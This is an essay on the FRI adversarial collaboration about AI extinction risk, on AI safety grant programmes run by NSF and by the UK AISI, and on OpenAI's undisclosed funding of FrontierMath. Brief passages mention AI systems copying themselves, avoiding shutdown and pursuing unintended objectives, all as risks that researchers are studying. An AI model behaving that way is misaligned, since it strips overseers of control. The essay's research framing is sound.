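By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Those 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the specialists and the superforecasters had done about equally well overall.

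That gives an outsider no reason to prefer one group's estimates for 2100. Even a clear winner would have helped little, since there were only 38 questions and several concerned the same few trends. A forecaster can also be wrong about how fast AI will improve but right about whether it will kill everyone. For example, the specialists expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more, but this is weak evidence about whether AI systems will try to harm people or whether governments will control them.

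### A second attempt with 22 people

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with fewer people and only one risk. It used adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree do research together, using questions and methods they have all accepted beforehand. In an early example from psychology, Miriam Erez and Gary Latham designed four experiments together and found out why they had reached different conclusions about whether people work harder towards goals they helped to set. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, so the institute had its participants look for events that might come before it and would change their minds about the risk.

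Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* how they chose the two groups. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had estimated the risk of extinction from AI at less than 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The organisers expected the 11 people in the concerned group to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. To recruit this group, they started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject.

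Every participant estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe counted as existential if humanity went extinct or suffered a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. This definition avoids the dispute over "Democratising Risk", about whether a peaceful society without advanced technology counts as a catastrophe, although no one can verify that a collapse lasts a million years.

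The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and spoke to a member of the other group every two weeks. Moderators from the institute led about 35 of these hour-long calls and asked each person to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Estimated risk by 2100 | Sceptics before | Sceptics after | Concerned before | Concerned after |
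|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The sceptics hardly changed their estimates. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of those six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to talk about regulation. The narrower gap is therefore poor evidence that the sceptics' arguments had persuaded the concerned participants.

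Such stubbornness is fairly normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% gave complicated answers, such as that each theory had "evolved a bit".

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that the groups simply misunderstood each other, because in a survey afterwards each could list most of the other's main arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's view left out the first argument on that group's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own list began with the argument that many things have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

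If a catastrophe requires five independent failures, each with a probability of 50%, the risk is about 3%. If survival instead requires five independent successes, each with a probability of 50%, the risk is about 97%. Two people could therefore agree on how likely each step is and still reach very different estimates of the total risk, because one thinks a catastrophe requires every step to go wrong and the other thinks survival requires every step to go right.

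### Finding and scoring cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Every two weeks the organisers turned about 11 of the best into precise questions. Participants spent around ten minutes on each, and later about an hour on each of the four most promising.

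For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high the risk from AI would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated the implied risk if the event did not happen. They scored each crux by its "value of information", which is how much a person expects to learn from the answer.

For example, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event by 2030. If the event happened, she would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and otherwise she would raise it to 29.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must still be 25%, because someone who expects to become less worried should be less worried now.

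The institute's published scores match a standard measure of uncertainty called entropy. For a probability *p*, it is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 0 for a certainty and 1 for a coin toss. The participant's uncertainty changes as follows:

| Situation | Probability of this situation | Her estimate of the risk | Her uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | – | 25% | 0.81 |
| The event happens | 20% | 6.2% | 0.34 |
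| The event does not happen | 80% | 29.7% | 0.88 |

After she learns the answer, her average uncertainty will be 20% of 0.34 plus 80% of 0.88, or about 0.77, so the crux removes about 5% of her uncertainty. Knowing whether AI would cause a catastrophe would remove all of it. This crux was about as informative as the best ones for the concerned group, whose median member's best question would remove 5.3%. The median sceptic's best question would remove 9.5%, but sceptics had much less uncertainty to remove.

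Many dramatic events turned out not to be cruxes. In *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public data from the project, a sceptic with the alias Eve gave a 15% chance of serious cyberattacks with AI by 2030. She put the risk of extinction at 3% whether or not they happened, so the question was not a crux for her.

The scores below are medians for each group:

| Possible event by 2030 | Uncertainty removed, concerned | Uncertainty removed, sceptics |
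|---|---|---|
| Respected AI safety researchers change their minds | 2.43% | 0% |
| Major powers go to war | 2.04% | 0% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Technologies that could cause extinction make progress | 0% | 0.45% |
| AI speeds up American economic growth | 0% | 0% |

Both groups would learn a lot from seeing people they trust change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because such a change would suggest surprising new evidence. Learning this way makes sense for one person but doesn't help a whole group much, because if every superforecaster waits for the others to become worried, none of them will.

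### How much one crux would narrow the gap

One of the few questions that mattered to both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them. The concerned group would be reassured if years of progress passed without one.

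To see how this could narrow the gap, imagine a concerned participant called Ann and a sceptic called Bob. The numbers are invented but close to the groups' real estimates:

| | Ann | Bob | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 25% | 1% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 24% | 0.1% | 23.9 |
| Risk if testers find them | 33% | 1% | 32 |
| Risk if they do not | 21% | 0.09% | 20.9 |

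If the testers find nothing, Ann becomes less worried and the gap narrows from 23.9 points to 20.9. If they find the abilities, both become more worried, but Ann's estimate rises by more points than Bob's, so the gap widens to 32. On average, Ann and Bob put the chance that the testers find the abilities at 13%. The expected gap is therefore 13% of 32 plus 87% of 20.9, or about 22.3 points.

The institute calculated that the gap for the median real pair would shrink from 22.7 points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%. It ranked questions with a logarithmic score, since a change from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%. On that scale, a positive finding would bring Ann and Bob much closer together, because the ratio of Ann's estimate to Bob's would fall from 240 to 33.

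No crux could have been expected to move the sceptics very far, because their estimates should already have reflected the chance that they would change their minds. If Bob thought there was a 20% chance that he would come to believe in a 1% risk, his estimate would already have to be at least 0.2%. The institute also did not ask what people would think if several cruxes came true together, so the 5% figures can't be added up. Five alarming discoveries together might raise someone's estimate by much more than the sum of their separate effects, or by little more than one discovery would if they all had the same cause.

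### What the groups really disagreed about

The two groups agreed more about the distant future than about this century. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically important areas by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad over the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned group. However, the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

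The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps.

One reader thought this was mostly a result of their position, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade smart people with good forecasting records should count heavily against it. That is a fair point, but those records come mainly from questions about the next two years, and the institute doesn't yet know how well the skill carries over to questions about the next 80.

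### What the researchers and the funder gained

The academics gained data they could hardly have collected from volunteers. They published a version of the tournament's results in the *International Journal of Forecasting* and released the anonymous forecasts and the code from the adversarial collaboration. More of the questions will have answers in 2030 and 2050, so other researchers will be able to test whether people who forecast the near future accurately are also accurate over longer periods.

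Open Philanthropy gained estimates that had held up against objections, and some idea of which evidence would change them. It also learned that skilled forecasters remained unconvinced after dozens of hours considering arguments that it found convincing. This is useful information for a funder that spends heavily on AI risk, even if the result is unwelcome.

The project still favoured its sponsor, Open Philanthropy, in some ways. Open Philanthropy's staff recommended people for the concerned group and reading for the sceptics, including essays by Holden Karnofsky, one of the organisation's founders. Most sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk, including one from Open Philanthropy. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no equivalent course in sceptical thinking for the concerned group.

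After the tournament, critics had complained that the superforecasters had never properly met the case for concern. The second project was partly a test of that complaint, so the imbalance was reasonable. It also makes the main result more convincing, because it should have pushed the sceptics' estimates up and they barely rose.

The objection about recruitment in the earlier tournament is harder to answer. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists worry about existential risk more than most people, so the median specialist may have been more worried than the median person in the same profession. One reader suggested that specialists willing to spend months on such a tournament might also be unusually open to strange ideas. He proposed recruiting a comparison group of equally busy academics who work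 on other subjects.

The organisers of the adversarial collaboration chose participants because they disagreed. The gap of more than 20 points between the groups therefore reflects this selection, and would be a poor guide to how opinion divides among AI researchers or the public.

The wording of the questions may matter even more. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about one in 15 million when they answered in odds. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible, because most specialists already had an opinion and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that even a much smaller effect could change the estimates enormously. The sceptics' final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a factor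 of 20,000, so they had not all settled on one well-considered number. Asking half of the next group of superforecasters for odds would be an easy way to test whether the format affects them.

Even if these replies are right and nobody's answer was biased, the sponsor influenced the agenda, because its interest decided the subject. The participants could propose cruxes, and one of them inspired the survey about the next thousand years, but they all spent two months on whether AI might end civilisation. That is roughly 1,200 hours in total if they worked about as long as the median member of their group.

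### Supporting the same policy for different reasons

People don't always have to settle a disagreement before they act. One sceptic in the collaboration thought governments should respond the same way whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high.

Maas and Stix (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, proposed a way of working together on this basis. They were concerned about a divide in AI policy between researchers who focus on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who focus on more advanced systems. They borrowed constitutional law's idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people can accept the same ruling without agreeing on why it is right. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), which summarises the proposal, adds that it was urgent because AI policy was still flexible, but the ways people described the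 problems and the policies they preferred could soon become fixed.

Suppose a law would make companies let outside inspectors test their AI models. A civil rights lawyer and a safety researcher can both support it without either having to convince the other. The lawyer supports it because the inspectors might catch a model that rejects job applicants by race, and the researcher because they might catch one that can copy itself.

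Such an agreement is fairly stable if the policy is specific and each side would want it even if the other's worries were baseless. It also helps if both sides think the policy's benefits far outweigh its drawbacks. If inspections are worthwhile whenever the risk of catastrophe is above 0.01%, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% and a concerned researcher who puts it at 20% can both support them. But if a ten-year halt to AI development is worthwhile only when the risk is above 5%, the same two people will disagree about it.

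The agreement can also break down after the law has passed. If the inspectors can afford only ten tests a year, the lawyer will want to use them all to check for discrimination, while the researcher will want to check for dangerous abilities. They could ignore their different reasons for supporting the law while campaigning, but now they disagree about how to spend the money because of them. They could prevent this by writing the division into the law, though they might then discover that they had never really agreed. This is more likely if the original text was vague. For example, a joint statement in favour of "responsible AI" doesn't commit its signatories to anything, because almost anyone can support it.

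The Cooperative AI Foundation depends on a similar arrangement. The Center on Long-Term Risk and the professors the foundation funds can support the same grants for different reasons, until the foundation has to choose between an elegant research problem and one directly relevant to threats.

Partners could use cruxes to anticipate such a break. The safety researcher might, for example, stop caring about inspections if no model has shown dangerous abilities by 2030. The lawyer would benefit from knowing this before relying on the researcher's support in 2031.

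## Government research calls funded together with outside organisations

In 2023 Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed to fund the same research for partly different reasons. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million to distribute to researchers studying how to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems, as part of its own work on the risks of advanced AI. NSF was also interested in more ordinary machines. Michael Littman of NSF told Federal News Network that the agency wanted software that stays safe as it adapts to new data. The programme borrowed ideas from the engineering of bridges and aircraft.

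The British government launched a larger fund in 2025, with AI companies among its partners. Academics apply to a public body in both programmes, so they can receive outside money without approaching the donor.

### What NSF asked for

NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years, funded together with Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures. If private funders contributed only $5 million, NSF itself paid for three quarters of the programme. In each of two rounds, up to five teams could win up to $800,000 each, and up to four could win up to $1.5 million each. Only American universities and nonprofit research organisations could apply.

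A learning-enabled system, such as a self-driving car or a chatbot, has a part that learns from data. For NSF, safety included coping with rare extreme events, unfamiliar surroundings and human error. Applicants had to state precisely what safety meant for their whole system, list the conditions under which their safety guarantee would hold, and plan tests to support it.

NSF excluded projects that improve safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics". For example, suppose a self-driving car misjudges one road scene in 1,000. Its designers halve that error rate by correcting mistakes in ordinary daylight, but the car still fails in every dust storm, so passengers caught in one are no safer. To qualify for a grant, the designers would have to work on the dust storm failures, perhaps by making the car detect poor visibility and pull over.

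NSF also excluded research on protecting AI systems from attackers. This is a large omission, because an attacker may trick a system into dangerous behaviour, but NSF has other programmes for computer security.

Some of the call closely fits Open Philanthropy's concerns. It aims to prevent failures such as systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", the greatest fear of people who worry about losing control of AI. NSF also encouraged researchers to study the internal workings of trained models to find dangers that ordinary testing would miss. Open Philanthropy may have suggested these passages, but the published text doesn't show who drafted them. The three partners presented the goals as shared, and the only contacts for applicants were four NSF officials.

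### The review and the winners

NSF kept control of the selection. Its programme officers picked the reviewers, usually three to ten outside experts for each proposal, and senior staff checked the officers' recommendations. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures would "only observe the review process". They could read the panel summaries and anonymised reviews, and NSF would later send them the grantees' reports. Neither organisation's employees could take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

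As an observer, Open Philanthropy could still see which academics had good ideas that NSF could not afford to fund, which might help it decide whom to approach with its own grants.

In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. The winners came from well-known universities such as Harvard, Princeton and Berkeley, and from less famous ones such as Augusta University. Most of the winners study machines that move or control equipment. A team at the University of Virginia looks for rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails, then improves the software so it doesn't fail in the same way again. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley mainly study how power systems cope with unexpected events.

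Only two of the 11 project summaries focus on AI that generates text or other content. Harvard researchers are looking for mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended, in the near and long term. UCLA and the University of Illinois are developing ways to check and enforce limits on what such systems produce.

The wording of the call may have favoured robots and vehicles. A team can specify that a car must stay two metres from pedestrians and test whether it does. It is much harder to define what a chatbot must never do, and harder still to guarantee that it won't do it in any conversation. The reviewers might also have preferred familiar engineering problems, or few people may have proposed anything else. Comparing the winners with the rejected proposals would help to tell these explanations apart. Open Philanthropy could probably make this comparison from what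 it saw, but outsiders can't because NSF keeps reviews confidential.

NSF accepted applications for the second round until January 2024 and has since archived the call. Some of the research continues. According to an award summary on the website GrantEngine, a project that tests software on small self-driving cars is due to run until July 2027 with support from the partnership.

### The Alignment Project

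In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government's science department, launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. The fund started with about £15 million, and its first partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, the AI company Anthropic, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power.

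OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and several private funders joined the fund in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI promised $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total. It said that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe, and that it wanted to support ideas that people can pursue outside the leading AI companies. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is not listed as a partner.

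The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) based its research agenda on two questions: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides these questions by academic discipline, so that a mathematician or a psychologist can go straight to the relevant part. AISI also welcomes other ideas and suggests looking at lists of problems by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

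In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) openly tried to redirect researchers to AI alignment, inviting those who might have "never considered this topic before". *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants, so fewer than 8% of applications succeeded.

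Some of the winners seem to be taking up a new subject. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. They plan to apply the same methods to AI systems, including to what such systems should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Their colleague Ben Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training could produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk, according to his department, Stanford MS&E. His project is much closer to Open Philanthropy's original concern than most of the others NSF funded.

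The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and can come with computing power, which many university researchers cannot otherwise afford on the scale AI experiments require. At the launch, the technology news site DIGIT reported that up to £5 million in cloud computing credits would be available. AISI can also assign one of its own researchers to advise a project. Companies that apply may receive venture capital, in which an investor pays for the work in exchange for a share of the company.

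### How AISI chose the projects

Applicants first sent the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) a short outline. AISI researchers, called research sponsors, judged whether each project was relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it. They then spent several weeks helping shortlisted applicants write full proposals. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the sponsors could not sit on the final panel because they might favour proposals they had helped to write. After the panel made its recommendations, a selection board made the decisions.

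The independent panel is a good safeguard, but it came late in the process. AISI's own staff rejected about 700 proposals at the first stage, and only 41 failed at the end. The first stage also had a very tight timetable. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, AISI planned to close applications on 10 September and send out the results on 17 September. If it kept to this plan, its staff assessed about 160 outlines every working day.

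Industry can influence staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) without being a partner. AISI has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to a note for job applicants in its publication *The Alignment Project*. These recruits may share their former colleagues' views about which research is promising, though they also know the technology well enough to notice when a proposal would not work.

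Outside advisers also help set the direction of the research. They include Buck Shlegeris, who now runs Redwood Research, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, won one of the 60 grants, for an AI system designed to be safer by having less tendency to act on its own. Advising on the agenda is different from choosing the winners, and AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. But an adviser who helps decide which research is important has an advantage over other applicants, even if he takes no part in the panel's discussion of his own proposal.

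Partners can also influence which projects are chosen more directly, because each may score proposals by its own criteria. OpenAI said its contribution would not affect how AISI chooses projects, according to Particle's *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. This is fairly plausible for the first round, since applications had closed five months before OpenAI's contribution became public.

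In future rounds, whether a partner could block a proposal would depend on how AISI uses the partners' scores. Suppose a researcher proposes to show that a partner company's safety tests miss dangerous behaviour. If AISI averages all the scores, a low score from that company could prevent the proposal from being funded. The British government or a charity can still pay for the project if each partner decides only how to spend its own money. The published rules allow either method. They also allow partners to issue their own grant agreements, so some may well pay for particular projects.

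### Who can publish, change or end the work

The British government has published its standard terms in the *Grant Funding Agreement* of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which AISI belongs to. Grantees own whatever they produce and can spend part of the grant on publishing it. They must acknowledge the department's support, let it use the results free of charge, and keep its confidential information secret. The definition of confidential information is broad enough to include things people learn during the project, but the duty covers only information that belongs to the department, so it probably doesn't prevent researchers from publishing their own findings.

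The department has much more power over the work itself. It reviews each grant every month and may change the project's scope or funding with reasonable notice, whereas grantees may not change the project at all. Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice. A young researcher who has moved to another city for a one-year project could therefore learn in March that the money will stop in April. Established professors with other grants would cope with this much more easily.

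Grantees must also tell the department before they accept anyone else's money for the same project, and the department can refuse permission. Officials can therefore stop a company from quietly taking over a project, but they can also block a charity that only wants to pay for an extra year.

These terms apply only to the government's own grants, and other partners may set different ones. AISI told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the funder and the project, and that venture capital funding might come with extra rules about commercially sensitive information. Researchers should get these terms in writing before they start.

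NSF's call has no rule that the donors must approve a paper. Grantees must, however, name Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures in their publications.

### Where partners can influence a call

| Stage | NSF and Open Philanthropy | The Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the call | The partners share the stated goals | AISI publishes the agenda, with outside advisers |
| Choice of reviewers | NSF's officers choose them | AISI's staff screen outlines, then a separate panel judges |
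| Choice of winners | NSF decides and the donors observe | A selection board decides, but each partner may score proposals |
| Publication | No approval by donors, but grantees must name them | Depends on the funder |
| Renewal | Donors can decline to pay for another programme | Partners can leave, and AISI can postpone or cancel rounds |

Partners probably have the most influence over the text of the call, where safeguards are also weakest. Reviewers can only choose among the proposals they receive, and researchers whose subject is out of scope won't send one. NSF had strict rules about who could judge or join a proposal, but research on protecting AI from attackers was still ineligible under those rules once the call had excluded it. A simple safeguard would be to publish a draft of the call and invite comments from academics, who could then object to a missing topic before anyone had spent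 weeks on an application.

The Alignment Project's two questions are also limited to ways of making AI systems safe, which is useful to companies that want to sell those systems. There is no evidence that the companies asked for this focus, and AISI has good reasons of its own to want technical solutions. Whatever the reason, a political scientist who wants to study whether governments should halt AI development might reasonably think the fund is not for her, even though AISI accepts projects on policy and international relations that fit its priorities.

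Partners also have influence because they can decline to renew their funding if they dislike the results. NSF limited this influence by announcing both rounds and the total budget at the start, which would have made it awkward for a donor that disliked the first winners to withdraw before the second round.

The Alignment Project has been less predictable. AISI promised that applications for another round would open in summer 2026, but later announced that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. It gave no reason on the project's website, though it expects to offer other academic grants. An academic who had spent the spring preparing a proposal would have lost some of that work.

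Some critics doubt that the partners take the fund seriously. When OpenAI joined, DIGIT called £27 million a "rounding error" beside what companies spend on AI development, and pointed out that OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion. OpenAI's contribution is less than a thousandth of 1% of that valuation. This is a fair criticism of the companies' priorities, but even such a small contribution can give OpenAI influence. If OpenAI withdrew its fifth of the money, AISI would have to give up about 12 average-sized grants out of 60. Officials who know this may avoid topics that would annoy a partner, even if nobody has complained.

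### Does public review weaken the mission?

A funder that gives its money to a public agency can no longer insist on its own priorities. NSF reviewers consider whether a project would advance knowledge and benefit society, criteria that cover far more than the risks of advanced AI. Public review is also slow. NSF tries to decide within six months, whereas Coefficient Giving approved its grant for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute in 12 days.

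Whether joint funding is worthwhile for an outside funder depends on how much of the combined money goes to research it values. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the $20 million total, so it would break even if a quarter of the money went to such research. If it considered half of the projects useful, and they received half of the money, $10 million would go to useful research, twice what it paid. But suppose it had cared only about generative AI, the subject of two of NSF's first 11 projects. If the whole $20 million were divided in that proportion, about $3.6 million would go to generative AI, and Open Philanthropy would have done better to fund such projects directly, provided it could find equally good researchers.

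The funder's real gain would be smaller, because NSF might have paid for some of the same research anyway. But the narrow definition of useful research is probably too strict. The University of Wisconsin's project, for example, is about detecting data unlike anything a system has learned from, which could help a language model as well as a car.

Public review can also attract people who would never apply to the donor. A scientist who distrusts effective altruism may be willing to apply to NSF, and a tenure committee will probably be more impressed by an NSF grant than by one from an unfamiliar charity. Unlike the Cooperative AI Foundation, NSF set no special limit on indirect costs, so a university has less reason to discourage its staff from applying. If the results later worry politicians, the researchers can point out that independent experts chose the project.

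Receiving the money through a public agency changes little for someone who objects to its source. NSF disclosed the donors, and grantees must acknowledge Open Philanthropy in every paper. The arrangement helps more with the worry that a donor will control the work, because NSF's rules kept the donors out of the decisions. AISI's rules offer less assurance, since its partners may score proposals and set terms for publication.

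The response to the Alignment Project suggests that a government's name can attract many academics, including economists whom an AI safety charity might have struggled to reach. But the fund also offered up to £1 million and free computing power, which would have attracted academics to almost any funder. To find out how much its name mattered, AISI could survey applicants anonymously after making its decisions and ask whether they would have applied for the same money directly from OpenAI or from a foundation.

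## Mathematicians, Epoch AI and undisclosed funding from OpenAI

Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for the nonprofit Epoch AI in 2024 did not know that OpenAI was paying for their work or would receive most of the problems and solutions. By contrast, researchers who applied for NSF's grants on safe AI could read in the call for proposals that Open Philanthropy was paying for part of the programme.

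An academic who doesn't know who is funding a project can't refuse to work for a company they distrust. They may also accept a lower fee because they think they are helping a charity. Someone who wants the public to have early warning of dangerous AI may instead help a company build it sooner. If the funder's name comes out later, colleagues may doubt the results even if the work was sound.

Epoch AI studies trends in AI and their economic consequences. It created FrontierMath to test the limits of the best AI models in mathematics, using new problems that typically take an expert hours or days. The problems had to be unpublished, because a model might otherwise have learned the answers during training.

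### Hiring the problem writers

Epoch AI advertised for up to three people with doctoral-level mathematics in *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*. It offered full-time writers $2,000 a month plus $300 to $1,000 for each question, depending on difficulty, and expected them to earn about $10,000 a month. A writer would need to produce eight of the hardest questions or about 27 of the easiest to earn that much. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that more than 60 mathematicians contributed in total.

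Writers had to keep their questions off Slack, Discord and Google Drive, in case the answers ended up in the training data of a future model. Epoch did not name a funder in the advertisement. Mathematicians who followed these rules had good reason to assume that no AI company would see the questions.

### How the funding became public

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson announced the test in *FrontierMath* (2024) on 8 November. At the time, the best AI models could solve less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2%. A few hours earlier, Epoch had added a sentence to its research paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

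In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained about the undisclosed funding in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. Some days later Epoch published a fuller account, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch had approached several possible funders before OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, which OpenAI owned. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

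### What Epoch was allowed to say

Epoch described its contract in two slightly different ways. Besiroglu first wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the problems. Epoch later said that it had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but could have told contributors that an AI company was paying. It asked for permission before the November announcement and received it only shortly before OpenAI presented o3.

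Both descriptions can be true if the contract kept OpenAI's name and its access secret, but not the fact that an AI company was involved. Epoch told some mathematicians that an unnamed AI company was funding the project, but did not tell others. The contract would then explain why Epoch didn't name OpenAI, but not why it didn't tell all the mathematicians that an AI company was involved.

Some readers suspected that Epoch had kept quiet because mathematicians would have refused to take part. Another suggested that the staff who recruited the mathematicians may not have been the ones who dealt with OpenAI. There is no good evidence for either explanation. But according to the contractor, Epoch did not tell its problem writers about OpenAI even on 20 December, when it was free to. That is harder to excuse than its silence while a contract restricted what it could say.

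Besiroglu accepted that Epoch had made a mistake. He wrote that it should have negotiated harder and made openness with contributors a condition of the deal, because they "deserved to know who might have access to their work".

### How access could help OpenAI

Besiroglu said OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train its models on the problems. When Meyer (2025) reported on the dispute in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* on 21 January, OpenAI had not yet answered his question about whether it had used the problems to train o3. Nat McAleese of OpenAI then denied that it had, in statements collected by the EA Forum user bruce. McAleese wrote that OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after fixing o3's training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce. His account is more believable because the problems were written shortly before the announcement,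 but outsiders can't check it.

A company can also benefit from a test without training on it. If ten versions of a model would each solve 20% of such problems on average, and the company tries them all on the same 250, the best version will probably score about 24% by chance alone. Announcing that score would overstate the model's ability, even though no version has seen an answer.

Contributors who worried about AI safety had a different concern. If some of the ten versions really are better than others, a hard test helps the company find them and improve its models faster. This works much better if the company can run the test whenever it likes than if Epoch tests each finished model once. McAleese's statement rules out this use for o3 and its predecessor o1, but not for later models.

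It is unclear how much difference this made. OpenAI could have hired mathematicians itself, and one reader estimated that FrontierMath had cost only $400,000 to $2 million. But mathematicians who were happy to write for a research institute might have turned OpenAI down.

### The problems Epoch held back

Epoch's main safeguard was a holdout set, a group of problems it would keep from OpenAI to test OpenAI's models fairly. Besiroglu at first wrote as if this set already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said it was still being developed. Glazer believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

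Epoch AI then explained that the set would contain 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer thought withholding the solutions was almost worthless. He argued that if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI could pay others to do the same. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he compared OpenAI to a rich child who gets the exam questions early and hires help to prepare the answers.

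His objection is a good one, although no arrangement could have hidden the questions completely. Epoch has to send the questions to a company's computers to test a model that runs there, and a dishonest company might copy them. But a company that owns the questions has them earlier and can read them without breaking any rules.

A set of 50 problems is also small. A model that can solve 25% of such problems could easily score anywhere from 13% to 37% on it by chance. The set could show that a model had memorised most of the other answers, but not that it had gained a few percentage points.

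Romer also predicted, wrongly, that OpenAI would not let Epoch test o3 independently. Epoch published its results on 18 April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Epoch found a score of about 10%, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*.

The lower score does not prove that OpenAI cheated. OpenAI said it had tuned o3 for speed. A smaller model, o3-mini, had a similar gap, solving over 32% of the problems in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch's suggestion that OpenAI might have used better software around the model, given it more computing power, or tested it on different problems. A fairer check for cheating would run one model in the same way on problems OpenAI had seen in full and on problems it had not.

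### What the contributors thought

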